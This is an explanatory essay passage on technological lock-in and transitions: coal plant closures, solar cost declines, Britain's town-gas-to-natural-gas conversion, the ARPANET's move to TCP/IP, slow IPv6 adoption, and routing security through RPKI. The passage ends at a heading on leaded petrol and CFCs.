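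Owners also sue governments that restrict their plants. In 2009 Vattenfall brought a claim against Germany over environmental conditions for Moorburg, under a treaty that protects foreign energy investors, and settled after the authorities relaxed the conditions. The German company RWE opened a coal plant in the Netherlands in 2015, and when the Dutch government decided to ban coal power from 2030, RWE demanded about €1.4 billion under the same treaty. It later dropped that claim, and in 2022 a Dutch court rejected a separate demand for compensation. The threat of such claims may still discourage other governments, and it gives owners of young plants more bargaining power than owners of old ones.

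### Britain's exit and the American orders

Britain closed its last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, on 30 September 2024. Coal had supplied about 40% of the country's electricity in 2012, so the exit took twelve years. The government paid the owners of coal power stations no compensation for closing them.

The age of the plants helped. Most dated from the 1960s and 1970s, including Ratcliffe, which had run since the late 1960s. The newest large units, at Drax in Yorkshire, opened in 1986. European air pollution rules forced owners to fit expensive sulphur-removal equipment or close their plants by the end of 2015, and many owners of old plants chose to close them.

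Britain also raised the running cost of coal. From 2013 it charged power stations a carbon tax on top of the European carbon price, and the tax soon reached £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Coal plants emit 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and gas plants about 0.4, so the tax added £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. At the fuel prices of the time, that £9 difference was enough to shift much of the generation from coal to existing gas plants. Sunk construction costs favour keeping an old plant open only while its running cost stays low, and the tax raised that running cost.

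Wind power then supplied a growing share of electricity, and demand fell. In 2015, when most of the shift was already under way, the government announced that it would end coal power by 2025, and it later brought the date forward to October 2024. Drax kept four of its six units open by converting them to burn wood pellets, with a large subsidy. Critics dispute the climate benefit, but the conversion shows that an owner may be able to extend the life of a site even when its original fuel is being phased out. The move away from coal left Britain heavily dependent on gas, and during the energy crisis of 2022 the government paid several coal units to stay available for the winter.

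China and India cannot just wait for their coal plants to wear out. A plant there that was of average age in 2018 would not turn 40 until about 2046 or 2047, and both countries have added many more plants since.

The United States has an old coal fleet like Britain's, but in 2025 the federal government began to stop plants from closing. On 23 May, eight days before the J. H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to shut, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay available. The department used a law meant for electricity emergencies, which limits each order to 90 days. It has renewed the order repeatedly, including in 2026. In December 2025 it issued similar orders for plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado.

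The department argues that growing demand threatens the grid's reliability. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups have challenged the Campbell orders in court, arguing that no emergency existed. Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, had agreed with state regulators to close the plant and had arranged replacement capacity. The company reported a net cost of $80 million for running the plant from late May to the end of September 2025, and federal regulators allowed it to recover the costs from customers across much of the Midwest.

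In Colorado, one of the units the department ordered to stay available had broken down less than two weeks earlier. Its owners, who wanted to close it and would have to repair it, objected that the order took their property without compensation. Owners usually make that argument when a government wants to close their plant. The case suggests that law and politics can keep a plant open even after it has lost its economic advantage.

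### How subsidies made solar power cheap

The cost of closing a power station early depends on the cost of replacing it, and governments spent decades lowering the cost of solar power. In 2000 a German law obliged grid operators to buy solar power for 20 years at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price of electricity. The operators passed the extra cost on to their customers. According to Seto and colleagues, an earlier version of this policy attracted investors, whose industry associations then lobbied to keep it. Traditional power companies tried to have it overturned, and when they failed, investors were reassured and built even faster.

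The policy relied on a learning curve, in which each doubling of total production lowers the cost by a roughly constant percentage. For solar panels the long-run figure is about 20%, so after n doublings the cost is 0.8ⁿ times the starting cost. At that rate, a technology that begins at five times the price of its rival needs just over seven doublings to catch up, so total production must grow about 150-fold. Somebody has to pay the difference until then, although the subsidy for each unit shrinks as the cost falls.

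Solar power has gone down most of this curve. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar plant cost an average of 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.4 cents in 2023, a fall of about 90%. Over the same period, the world's solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts to about 1,400, roughly five doublings. A 20% fall for each doubling would have cut the cost by only about 68%. Larger plants, cheaper construction and cheaper loans probably account for much of the rest.

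A learning curve shows that cost fell as production grew, but it doesn't prove that the subsidies caused the fall. In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik examined why solar panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2012. They found that public and private research and development was the largest cause over the whole period, and that larger factories became almost as important after 2001. They concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key role, because higher sales gave firms a reason to do research and build big factories.

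German households paid for much of this through a surcharge on their bills, which covered all kinds of renewable power and peaked at nearly 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. Most of the benefit went to Chinese manufacturers, which took over most of the production with state support of their own, and to later buyers around the world, who got far cheaper panels than the Germans who had bought first. A utility that pays for a demonstration reactor also bears costs that mostly benefit others, but solar panels are small enough for factories to make millions of them and learn from the repetition.

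Cheaper solar power has greatly reduced the carbon price at which a new solar plant can undercut an existing coal plant. Suppose an old coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run. When solar power cost $460 per megawatt-hour, as in 2010, the carbon price would have had to reach about $480 per tonne. With solar power at $44, it would have to reach about $16. This comparison ignores the cost of supplying power at night from batteries or other plants, so it understates how long an owner can earn money by keeping a coal plant available.

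### New plants on top of old ones

Cheap solar power does not automatically close coal plants. The world's coal capacity grew by 3.5% in 2025 while coal-fired generation fell by 0.6%, according to figures that IET's *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation* cites from Global Energy Monitor, a group that tracks power plants. The average gigawatt of coal capacity therefore produced about 4% less electricity than the year before.

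New clean plants first have to meet growth in demand. Suppose a grid supplies 100 units of electricity, 70 of them from fossil fuels, and demand rises by 4 units a year. If clean plants add 3 units a year, fossil generation still rises by 1. It falls only when clean plants add more than 4 units, and even then an owner may run a fossil plant less instead of closing it.

Electricity worldwide seems to have been close to this turning point. Power-sector emissions rose by 1.6% in 2023 and 1.2% in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025). They then fell by 0.9% in 2025, according to Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*. The same researchers calculate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 Gt of emissions that year. That figure counts what the world would have emitted without the clean plants,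 so it can be very large while actual emissions hardly change. One year's fall is weak evidence of a lasting decline. Total fossil fuel emissions are likely to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but mainly because of lower oil use, which researchers suspect results from the war in Iran.

China's coal plans offer evidence for both sides of the dispute. Carbon Brief's *Rush for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* reports that developers submitted new or revived proposals for a record 161 gigawatts of coal plants that year, although many existing plants were running at half their capacity. If all the proposed plants were built and ran at half capacity for 40 years, they would emit about 25 Gt of CO2. More solar and wind power could reduce their running hours and keep emissions well below that. Global Energy Monitor argues that adding plants when coal generation is not growing makes the whole fleet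 run less and earn less.

Weak earnings need not lead to closure, however. Since 2024 China has paid coal plants for being available as well as for the electricity they sell. This suits a grid that needs backup on dark, windless days, and it could let coal plants run far less than committed-emissions estimates assume. It also gives their owners a steady income and a reason to resist closure. The plants and the rules for paying them are still developing together, as in Unruh's account of lock-in.

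Locke writes in *From the Executive Director* that the United States has mostly stopped building coal plants but now leads the world in gas plants under development, partly because of demand from data centres. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that every 12 gigawatts of new gas capacity commits the world to emitting about 1 gigatonne of carbon dioxide.

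## Britain's change from town gas to natural gas

Between 1967 and 1977 the British gas industry switched almost every main in the country from town gas to natural gas, and altered or replaced the appliances of more than 13 million customers. Changing the gas in a network is harder than closing a coal-fired power station, because every cooker and heater on a main burns the same gas, while the homes a power station supplies need no changes when it closes.

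### Why old appliances could not burn the new gas

British gasworks had made town gas since the early nineteenth century, mostly from coal. According to Thomas's *Lessons Learnt*, a history partly funded by gas network companies, coal gas was about 52% hydrogen, 27% methane and 7.5% carbon monoxide. Natural gas is about 91% methane and contains no carbon monoxide.

Natural gas gives about twice as much heat per cubic metre as town gas and needs about twice as much air. A town gas burner burning natural gas would therefore get too little air, and incomplete burning produces soot and carbon monoxide. Methane flames also spread much more slowly than hydrogen flames. If gas leaves a burner faster than the flame can travel back towards it, the flame lifts off and may go out, letting unburned gas escape into the room.

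Fitters had to replace the jet that fed gas to the burner, and often the burner as well. Most town gas burners had relied on the air around the flame, while the new burners mixed air with the gas before it burned. Some of the new burners also had small extra flames to hold the main flame in place.

### Converting the gas or the appliances

In 1949 the government nationalised more than 1,000 local gas businesses and grouped them into 12 regional boards, with a Gas Council to coordinate them. Suitable coal was becoming scarce and expensive, so the boards experimented with oil, lower-grade coal and imported natural gas. Arapostathis, Carlsson-Hyslop and Pearson (2013) describe the old system as already losing stability in this period. Natural gas therefore did not have to displace a cheap, settled technology.

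Ships brought liquefied natural gas from Algeria to Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, enough to meet about a tenth of Britain's gas demand. The boards turned it into town gas in reforming plants. These plants were a gateway technology because they let old appliances run on gas made from a new fuel. When companies found large gas fields under the North Sea in 1965 and 1966, the industry had to decide whether to build many more of these plants or convert the appliances.

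Thomas reports that the industry estimated it would cost £400 million to convert appliances to natural gas and £110 million to build a new transmission pipeline. Reforming all the natural gas into town gas would have cost more than £2 billion, including the extra pipes and storage needed to meet rising demand. Conversion avoided much of that expense because existing pipes could deliver twice as much energy if they carried natural gas directly. These were the industry's own estimates, and the difference in cost would have been smaller if demand had stayed flat. Even so, conversion could have cost three times as much as expected and still been cheaper.

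### The Canvey Island trial

The first large trial ran on Canvey Island from 23 May to 6 August 1966. It covered 7,885 customers and about 22,500 appliances. The board surveyed every home beforehand, and manufacturers made kits of replacement parts for the models it found.

Engineers divided the island into 24 sectors of 300 to 400 customers. On conversion day, they worked through a fixed sequence:

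1. From eight in the morning, fitters turned off the gas at every house in the sector. If nobody answered, they cut off the supply outside.
2. Engineers closed the valves that admitted town gas and opened vents at the edge of the sector.
3. They let in natural gas and tested each vent until no town gas remained. This part was usually over by half past ten.
4. Fitters returned to each house, tested the pipes for leaks, and converted the cooker first so that the family could have a hot meal that evening.
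5. They disconnected and labelled the other appliances, which they converted over the next few days or took to a workshop.

The trial conversion cost £32 to £40 per customer instead of the expected £25. Fitters took four times as many appliances to the workshop as planned, mainly because wash boilers and gas fires were difficult to convert on site. The Consumers' Association said the trial would count as a success only if the boards eliminated its many problems in later conversions. Sir Henry Jones, the Gas Council's chairman, announced the national conversion the same year.

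### The national programme

A second trial began in Burton on Trent in May 1967. Many homes there had gas central heating, and engineers learned to size sectors by the number of appliances instead of the number of customers. The main programme started in April 1968.

By autumn 1967 the Gas Council's appliance laboratory had identified about 8,000 models and given each a number so fitters could order the right conversion kit. Manufacturers agreed that all appliances made after June 1967 would work on either gas with little alteration, which stopped the stock of difficult appliances from growing while the programme ran. Models that had been out of production for over 15 years usually had no kit, and the boards offered discounts on new appliances to persuade owners to replace them.

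A medium-sized town needed several hundred new valves to separate its sectors, and crews had to dig a hole for each. Engineers then tested every sector by closing all its valves and feeding it through a bypass at slightly reduced pressure. If they could not keep the pressure down, gas was entering through an unmapped pipe. They usually ran these tests after midnight, and checked the weather forecast and the television schedules because a popular programme could raise demand.

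| Date | Customers converted |
|---|---|
| March 1968 | about 50,000 |
| February 1970 | over 1.25 million |
| May 1971 | over 3.75 million |
| May 1977 | about 13.4 million |

The last figure comes from Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, and includes 12.9 million domestic customers with 32.4 million appliances. Only about 65,000 customers were left to convert, so the industry finished ahead of its original deadline of the end of 1978. A minister put the average pace at 1.34 million customers a year, and the Rapid Transition Alliance gives a peak of 2.3 million. About 20,000 people worked on the programme, twice the number planned.

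The final cost was about £577 million, or £43 per customer, compared with an estimate of £400 million at 1966 prices. The minister thought that adjusting for inflation would show a very substantial saving. Retail prices roughly tripled between 1966 and 1977, but the industry probably spent much of the money before the steepest rises, so the real cost may have been close to the estimate.

Gasworks closed as natural gas replaced their output. Planners prioritized areas with worn-out works or overloaded mains, and delayed conversion where a board still had a contract to buy gas from coke ovens. Gasworks employees lost their jobs, and the Gas Council and trade unions produced a booklet about other work in the industry. Historic England's *The Manufactured Gas Industry* records that most of the buildings have since been demolished.

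### What made the change possible

Public ownership put the gasworks and the pipes under one industry, removing the kind of divided control that had kept Britain's small coal wagons in use. By one later estimate, the industry wrote off about £450 million of gas-making plant. A private gasworks owner would have had good reason to resist that loss, but the money was already spent, and the public industry gained far more from cheaper gas and doubled pipe capacity.

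The regional boards' powerful chairmen had to give up some independence before the Gas Council could plan supplies and buy conversion kits for the whole country. A single national owner was probably helpful but not essential, since the Netherlands converted 2 million customers in four and a half years with what the minister called a more fragmented organisation (Hansard, 1977).

Households that refused conversion had to find another fuel. But the Gas Act of 1948 required the boards to pay for converting domestic appliances, and Canvey's customers also received a price cut of one penny per therm, a unit of heat. Thomas considers these savings the most persuasive argument for residents, many of whom were content with the old gas. Disputes arose mainly when fitters found an existing fault and the customer had to pay to repair it.

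Appliance manufacturers also profited from the change. One group of companies, Radiation, supplied conversion kits for more than three million cookers and two million water heaters. Companies that might otherwise have defended town gas therefore stood to gain from its replacement.

The industry could keep its pipes but had to treat the joints. About 24 million joints contained jute, which the moisture in town gas had kept swollen and tight. Natural gas was dry, so the jute shrank and the joints leaked. Some gas boards added steam to the gas until researchers found a cheaper chemical that swelled the fibres again.

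### Complaints and safety

In February 1970, a minister said that about one conversion in five needed further attention (Hansard (1970)). In special checks, the Gas Council found faults in 25% of cookers and 39% of water heaters, even among basic models that engineers had expected to convert easily. Better training and redesigned kits reduced return visits. Another minister later put complaints at one in 1,000, but he was apparently counting letters to members of Parliament, which would miss most people who asked the fitter to come back.

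Reports of explosions caused more alarm. In March 1970 the government asked Frank Morton, a professor of chemical engineering at Manchester, to investigate the safety of natural gas as a fuel. It refused to include the conversion programme in the inquiry (Hansard (1970)), even though critics were mainly worried about the fitters' work. Morton reported in July. The government called his findings "reassuring" about natural gas and began to carry out his main recommendations (Hansard (1970)). New gas safety regulations followed in 1972.

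The largest safety gain came from removing carbon monoxide from the supply. Many people had died from town gas poisoning, by accident or suicide. In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) found that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Domestic gas accounted for over 40% of suicides in 1963 and under 1% in 1975, so most people at risk evidently did not switch to another method. The decline began before most homes had natural gas, because newer processes for making town gas from oil had already lowered its carbon monoxide content. Natural gas can still produce carbon monoxide in a faulty or badly ventilated appliance.

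### Moving the same homes off natural gas

Natural gas supplied half of the domestic energy market by 1980. The National Audit Office's *Giving Customers a Choice* (1999) counted about 20 million domestic customers, about 7 million more than the industry had converted. More than two-thirds of British households now heat with gas, so the programme's success has made moving households off gas a large task.

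The main alternative is the heat pump, which uses electricity to draw heat from outdoor air or the ground. *Heat pump deployment statistics* (2026), from the government's energy department, DESNZ, shows about 53,000 installations in existing homes in 2025. There were 20,895 in the first half of 2026, down 22% on a year earlier. The government wants 450,000 installations a year by 2030, but that target includes new homes, which the department's figures leave out. In research reported in FE News' *Installer readiness grows but limited opportunity slows the shift to heat pumps* (2026), the manufacturer Baxi puts total heat pump sales in 2025 at over 125,000, less than a third of the target.

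Boilers wear out fast enough for a much quicker change. If 20 million boilers last 15 years each, about 1.33 million need replacing every year, almost exactly the average pace of the earlier conversion. In 2025, heat pumps fitted in existing homes equalled only about 4% of that number. Most owners evidently replaced a worn-out boiler with another boiler.

A new boiler works with the existing pipes and radiators, while a heat pump often needs larger radiators and a hot water tank. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's fiscal forecaster, expects most homes to need new equipment and better insulation. The OBR's *Decarbonising domestic heating* adds that it is often unclear which technology suits which home. A heat pump typically costs around £13,000 to install, so a household may still pay several thousand pounds after a grant, whereas the gas board paid for the conversion in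 the 1970s.

Running costs are also less favourable. A heat pump delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, while a boiler delivers about 0.9 for each unit of gas. The heat pump is therefore cheaper to run only if electricity costs less than about 3.3 times as much as gas. The ratio in Britain has been nearer four in recent years.

War in the Middle East has since raised fossil fuel prices and interest in heat pumps. *Iran war response drives record UK heat pump grant applications* (Lynas, 2026) reports that applications were 81% higher in July 2026 than in June, though the government had also increased support for homes that burn heating oil. *Boiler Upgrade Scheme* (BusinessGreen, 2026) reports that applications set another record in October and that analysts warned the money could run out. Many of these applications should lead to installations not yet in the half-year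 figures.

But the October budget cut the grant scheme's funding by about £700 million, according to pv magazine's *Heat pump grant survives, new loans for solar and battery storage* (2026). Baxi estimates that this removes support for around 100,000 heat pumps between 2027 and 2030. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government also announced it would remove the standing charge for gas, a fixed fee for being connected. This lowers bills but removes one saving a household could make by leaving the gas network.

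Some in the gas industry would prefer to keep the pipes and change the gas again, this time to hydrogen. In January 2026 the gas data company Xoserve featured Thomas discussing the earlier conversion as a guide to planning such a change (Xoserve, 2026). The government had planned to test hydrogen heating in a whole neighbourhood, but in 2023 it dropped the proposed trial at Whitby, near Ellesmere Port, after strong local opposition. Later that year it cancelled another in Redcar because too little hydrogen was available, and in 2024 it shelved plans for a larger pilot. Canvey Island also had reluctant residents, but they lived next to a gas terminal and could be offered cheaper fuel.

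Hydrogen is unlikely to be cheaper. Making it from natural gas costs more than burning the gas directly. If producers make it from electricity at 75% efficiency and a boiler turns 90% of it into heat, each unit of heat takes about 1.5 units of electricity, while a heat pump needs about a third of a unit.

A household can install a heat pump without waiting for its neighbours, which is an advantage over the 1970s programme, but the gas network has to keep running for everyone who still uses gas. The UK government's *Midstream gas system* considers how to recover the network's costs from a shrinking number of customers. If half of them leave and the cost of the network stays the same, each remaining customer's share doubles, and those who stay may include tenants and people who cannot afford a heat pump. A network company can save little by closing mains until whole streets have switched, because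 a single gas boiler keeps a main in use.

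## The internet's addressing and routing protocols

A protocol is a set of rules that lets computers exchange data. Protocols can be hard to replace, even though they exist mostly as software, which costs almost nothing to copy and should be far easier to change than the gas in a main. In 1983 the managers of the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, replaced its main protocol, and nearly every site had switched within six months of the deadline. Engineers published a successor to part of the new protocol in 1995, but thirty years later roughly half of the world's internet users still could not use it.

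### The ARPANET's deadline

The ARPANET opened in 1969. Its computers communicated through the Network Control Program (NCP), which did not suit the radio and satellite networks that the Defense Department was also developing. Work on a protocol for all of these networks began in 1973 and produced TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each machine an address and moves packets of data between networks, while the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets in order and resends any that go missing.

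The sites had plenty of warning. In July 1980, Haughney (1980) told them in the *ARPANET Newsletter* that the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, would replace NCP within three years and that they might want to start budgeting for the software. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, had already begun persuading people to write versions of it for as many operating systems as possible. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, Cerf (2009) recalls spending almost five years on this and pressing for a compulsory switch only once those versions existed.

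The network was still small. *Internet growth* (1999) lists 213 hosts in August 1981 and 235 in May 1982. Figures for 1983 range from about 200 to over 500, partly because host lists had begun to include machines on other networks connected to the ARPANET.

Postel's (1981) *NCP/TCP transition plan* made each organisation responsible for converting its own hosts. Organisations were to start by January 1982 and finish by November, and NCP would end on 1 January 1983. In the meantime, a few relay hosts that ran both protocols would act as gateways for mail, files and remote logins. The relays were clumsy to use, because to fetch a file, a user had to log in to the relay, copy the file onto it, and then copy it again to their own machine.

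Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of hosts that had only NCP by the number that had only TCP/IP. This gives the number of pairs that could not communicate directly.

| Date | Hosts with both | NCP only | TCP/IP only | Pairs needing a relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 20 | 178 | 2 | 356 |
| May 1982 | 60 | 135 | 25 | 3,375 |
| September 1982 | 100 | 85 | 45 | 3,825 |
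| December 1982 | 155 | 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 31 December 1982 | 170 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Postel called these numbers "rather speculative", but they show why it helped a great deal to have most hosts run both protocols for a while. If the original 200 hosts had split evenly between the two, 10,000 pairs would have needed a relay. The relay load is heaviest midway through the change, so a transition that stalls there leaves whoever runs the relays carrying that load.

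The agency could also enforce its deadline, because it controlled the switches that carried all ARPANET traffic and engineers could set them to reject NCP. They did so for four hours on 1 October 1982, and Haughney's newsletter announced full-day tests for 15 November and for 13 and 14 December. During a test, a site that had not converted lost its connection, which showed it what to expect in January. This power did not extend to independent networks, which could go on using NCP internally, as BTW Media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover* points out.

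### New Year's Day 1983

Many sites were not ready. On 23 December, Nedved, Lamb and Wactlar (1982) told computer users at Carnegie Mellon University that it had reasonably stable contact with only five other sites under the new protocol, and that they expected poor service for several months. Digital Equipment Corporation had released a test version of TCP/IP for one of its widely used operating systems only eight days earlier. But Johnson and Muuss (1982) had told readers of an email digest that the date was "rock solid", and the agency kept to it.

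Andrew Malis had written the code that made the switches reject NCP. In *Question*, Malis (2020) describes spending New Year's Day at the network's operations centre, cutting off hosts one at a time and taking calls from unhappy site managers. A site could apply for a temporary exemption if it explained why it needed one and gave a schedule for converting. By 13 January, according to Haughney's newsletter, 44 addresses had exemptions, including the network's own information centre. Of these exemptions, 25 were due to expire on 1 February, and the latest expiry date given was 1 May.

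For *Who talks TCP?*, Smallberg (1983) tried to connect to each of 323 listed addresses on 11 January. Only 171 accepted a remote login over TCP, and 145 accepted mail. The results overstate the number of hosts that had not adopted TCP, since 64 machines did not respond at all and may have been switched off, and some of the addresses belonged to other networks. In *Grace Hopper, Unix epoch, ARPAnet converted to TCP/IP*, Chiappa (2018) remembers that most ARPANET hosts were running both protocols before the deadline.

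The trouble with the switch to TCP/IP came mainly from new software that people had not tested together. Braden, in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, calls the switch "pretty much a non-event" for UCLA's central computer, which had run TCP/IP for several years, but at another Californian site the operations manager worked around the clock for several days to fix bugs. Muuss, Torek and Clark (1983) circulated a list of faults in mail programs. One bug held back the end of a message until the sending machine gave up waiting. The receiving machine then accepted the message, but the sender recorded a failure and sent it again, so people got duplicates. Other programs rejected each other's mail because a revision the previous August had changed a comma in the address format to a colon.

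Alex McKenzie, a network engineer whom Malis quotes, wrote that the conversion was complete by June 1983. The change was therefore less sudden than people often assume, but a few months of broken mail was a small disruption for moving a whole network.

InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* argues that today's internet is too large for anyone to repeat the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP. Size does make such a switch harder, but the British gas industry converted more than 13 million customers by working through them sector by sector. The gas industry and the ARPANET each had an organisation that could shut off the old system, and nobody has that power over the internet as a whole.

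### Why IPv6 cannot simply replace IPv4

IPv4, the version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, uses 32-bit addresses. This allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which looked ample when the network had a few hundred hosts. By the early 1990s engineers could see that a worldwide commercial network would use them up. In 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes internet standards, published IPv6, whose 128-bit format allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses.

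IPv4 and IPv6 machines cannot communicate directly. Every packet carries the addresses of its sender and recipient, and an IPv4 packet has only 32 bits for each, so a machine that supports only IPv4 cannot address a reply to an IPv6 machine. Any longer address would have caused the same problem for machines already in service, although critics often blame the designers for not making IPv6 backward compatible. The designers could perhaps have made the two versions more alike, but this would not have removed the problem.

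The designers expected each network to run both IPv4 and IPv6 for a time, as most ARPANET hosts had run two protocols, and to drop IPv4 once everyone had IPv6. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, has pointed out that this plan required networks to finish the change while IPv4 addresses were still available, but networks had little reason to hurry.

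Suppose 100 websites use IPv4 and 10 of them have added IPv6. A user with only IPv6 can reach 10 sites. A user with IPv4 can already reach all 100, so adding IPv6 brings no new ones. Staff who add it must also learn a second protocol, test equipment with it and maintain two sets of security rules. Even when 95 of the sites have IPv6, a user who gives up IPv4 loses the other five. As late as 2025, GitHub, where programmers store and share much of the world's software, offered its main site only over IPv4. One such site can keep thousands of networks using IPv4.

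When the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, well under 1% of users connected to Google over IPv6.

### How address translation relieved the shortage

The internet kept growing after 2011 because many devices can share one IPv4 address. The technique, network address translation (NAT), works like this in a home:

1. The router has one public address. It gives each device a private address, which millions of other homes also use.
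2. When a phone sends a packet, the router replaces the phone's private address with its own public one, adds a port number, and records which device that number stands for.
3. The reply comes back to the public address with the same port number. The router looks up the number and passes the packet to the phone.

Internet providers can do the same thing on a larger scale, so that many households share an address. Each address has 65,536 port numbers, of which the first 1,024 are usually reserved. If each household gets 1,000 of the rest, 64 households can share one address. A provider with a million customers then needs about 15,600 addresses instead of a million. Addresses have cost roughly $30 each on the resale market in recent years, so the provider would spend about $470,000 instead of $30 million. It also has to buy translation equipment, but the saving is still large.

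Engineers published address translation in 1994, a year before IPv6, and presented it as a short-term measure. It spread quickly because a network could adopt it and benefit at once without anyone else changing anything, since websites handle a shared address like any other. Address translation has let the old protocol absorb decades of growth that would otherwise have pushed networks toward IPv6. The rotary converter, the earlier example of a gateway technology, had the opposite effect, because it helped the newer system, alternating current, absorb direct current.

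Network address translation prevents an outside machine from starting a connection to a device behind the translator, so video calls and online games often need extra servers to connect people. Investigators who trace an address may find dozens of households behind it. Many translators also handle only the established transport protocols, which makes it hard to introduce new ones. These problems mostly affect software developers, the police and users, but the network operator decides whether to adopt IPv6.

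The resale price of an IPv4 address rose above $50 around 2021 and has since fallen a long way, which suggests that the shortage is not getting worse. Huston thinks a change in how the internet works has also eased the shortage. Many websites now share a single address, and the browser identifies the one it wants by name. Companies also store copies of popular content close to users, so less traffic crosses the whole internet. If names now serve many of the purposes that addresses used to serve, a unique address for every device is less valuable than the designers of IPv6 assumed.

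### Who has switched to IPv6

APNIC measures IPv6 adoption by placing online advertisements with a script that asks the user's browser to fetch one item available only over IPv4 and another only over IPv6. It weights the results by each country's number of internet users. In 2025 about 40% of users worldwide could fetch the IPv6 item. Google, which counts the share of its own users who connect over IPv6, reported between 45% and 50% in the second half of that year. Google's figure is higher partly because Google has few users in China. The figure also rises at weekends, when people leave office networks that still run only IPv4.

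IPv6 adoption varies widely between countries. In APNIC's 2025 measurements, India, France and Germany had adoption rates of about 70% or more and the United States somewhat over half, while Spain was near 10% and much of Africa was lower still. Wealth does not explain these differences. A few large companies provide most of the connections in each country, so their decisions largely determine the national figure.

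India's figure is due in large part to Reliance Jio, a mobile company that launched in 2016 and soon had hundreds of millions of customers. It had no old network to protect and could get far fewer IPv4 addresses than it needed. A mobile company in that position can give phones only IPv6 addresses and translate their traffic when they contact a site that uses only IPv4. This use of translation helps IPv6 because it lets a company leave IPv4 without losing access to the sites that remain on it. In France, the telecoms regulator required companies that won the main 5G frequencies to support IPv6 from the end of 2020, which is about as close as any recent case comes to the ARPANET's deadline.

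In *The IPv6 Transition* (2024), Huston fitted a straight line to IPv6 adoption since 2020 and found that it would reach 100% in late 2045, fifty years after the first specification. This is more an illustration than a forecast, since adoption could speed up if large sites began to drop IPv4, or level off if translation remained good enough.

Nearly every phone and laptop has supported IPv6 for well over a decade, so the cost of copying software has very little to do with the pace of IPv6 adoption. The remaining work lies in tens of thousands of separately managed networks, each of which has to configure and test its own equipment for a benefit that depends on what the others do. Unlike a pipe, which is hard to replace because someone has to dig up the street, IPv4 is hard to replace because so many people would have to stop needing it at about the same time.

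### Checking who may announce a route

The internet's routing has needed to change for a different reason, safety. Each of those networks uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the information on. BGP dates from 1989, when network operators mostly knew and trusted one another, and the protocol itself cannot check whether an announcement is true.

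In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered internet providers to block YouTube. To comply, Pakistan Telecom announced a route for some of YouTube's addresses inside its own network, so that requests would fail. The announcement leaked to the company's international carrier, which passed it on to the rest of the world. Routers follow the announcement that covers the smaller block of addresses, and Pakistan Telecom's block was smaller than YouTube's, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was lost. The carrier withdrew the false route after about two hours.

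The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The registries that distribute internet addresses issue digital certificates to the organisations that hold those addresses. A holder uses its certificate to sign a statement of which network may announce its addresses and how small the announced blocks may be. Other networks download these statements and compare them with the announcements they receive. An announcement that contradicts a signed statement is invalid, and the network can reject it. If YouTube had signed its routes and Pakistan Telecom's carrier had made this check, the carrier would not have passed on the false route.

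Signing routes and checking signatures are each of little use without the other. If 10% of routes have signatures and 10% of networks check them, a randomly chosen network has a 1% chance of rejecting a false announcement for a randomly chosen route. If both figures are 50%, the chance is 25%. The first operators to adopt RPKI therefore gained little, as did the first adopters of IPv6.

Even so, it has spread considerably. The registries began offering certificates around 2011, and in May 2024 the share of IPv4 routes that were signed passed 50%, according to a monitor run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Doug Madory and Job Snijders, who study internet routing, estimated that these routes carried about 70% of traffic. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from its peers in 2019, and most of the largest international carriers have since done the same. Madory and Snijders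 found in 2022 that being invalid cut a route's reach across the internet by between half and two-thirds.

An operator can adopt RPKI without losing contact with other networks, because they still accept unsigned routes. It also does not have to run two systems side by side indefinitely. A few big carriers can protect many other networks. When a carrier rejects a false route, its customers do not receive the route from that carrier, even if they have done nothing themselves.

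Several things encouraged operators to act, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The registries made signing as simple as filling in a web form, and volunteers wrote free software for checking. Further accidents and some thefts made the danger obvious. In 2014 the Internet Society started a programme in which networks publicly commit to good routing practice, and in 2020 the web company Cloudflare published a page where anyone could test whether their provider rejected invalid routes. Governments mostly acted later. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that the largest American providers be required to report on their routing security plans.

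The checks have also introduced a new cause of outages. In January 2024 an intruder got into Orange Spain's account at the European registry, which had a weak password, and altered the company's signed statements. Networks that checked the statements rejected Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost service for several hours. Ten years earlier, few networks would have rejected the routes, because hardly any were checking.

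RPKI also confirms only where a route starts. A network can still pass on a genuine route that it shouldn't have, and draw in traffic it cannot handle. BGPsec, a standard from 2017, addresses forged paths by having every network on the path sign the route. It requires more of routers and gives little protection unless all the networks on a path use it, and almost no networks do. Engineers are now putting more effort into a simpler scheme, in which each network publishes a signed list of its providers so that others can spot implausible paths. This scheme can catch some errors even when only a few networks take part.

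## Leaded petrol and CFCs

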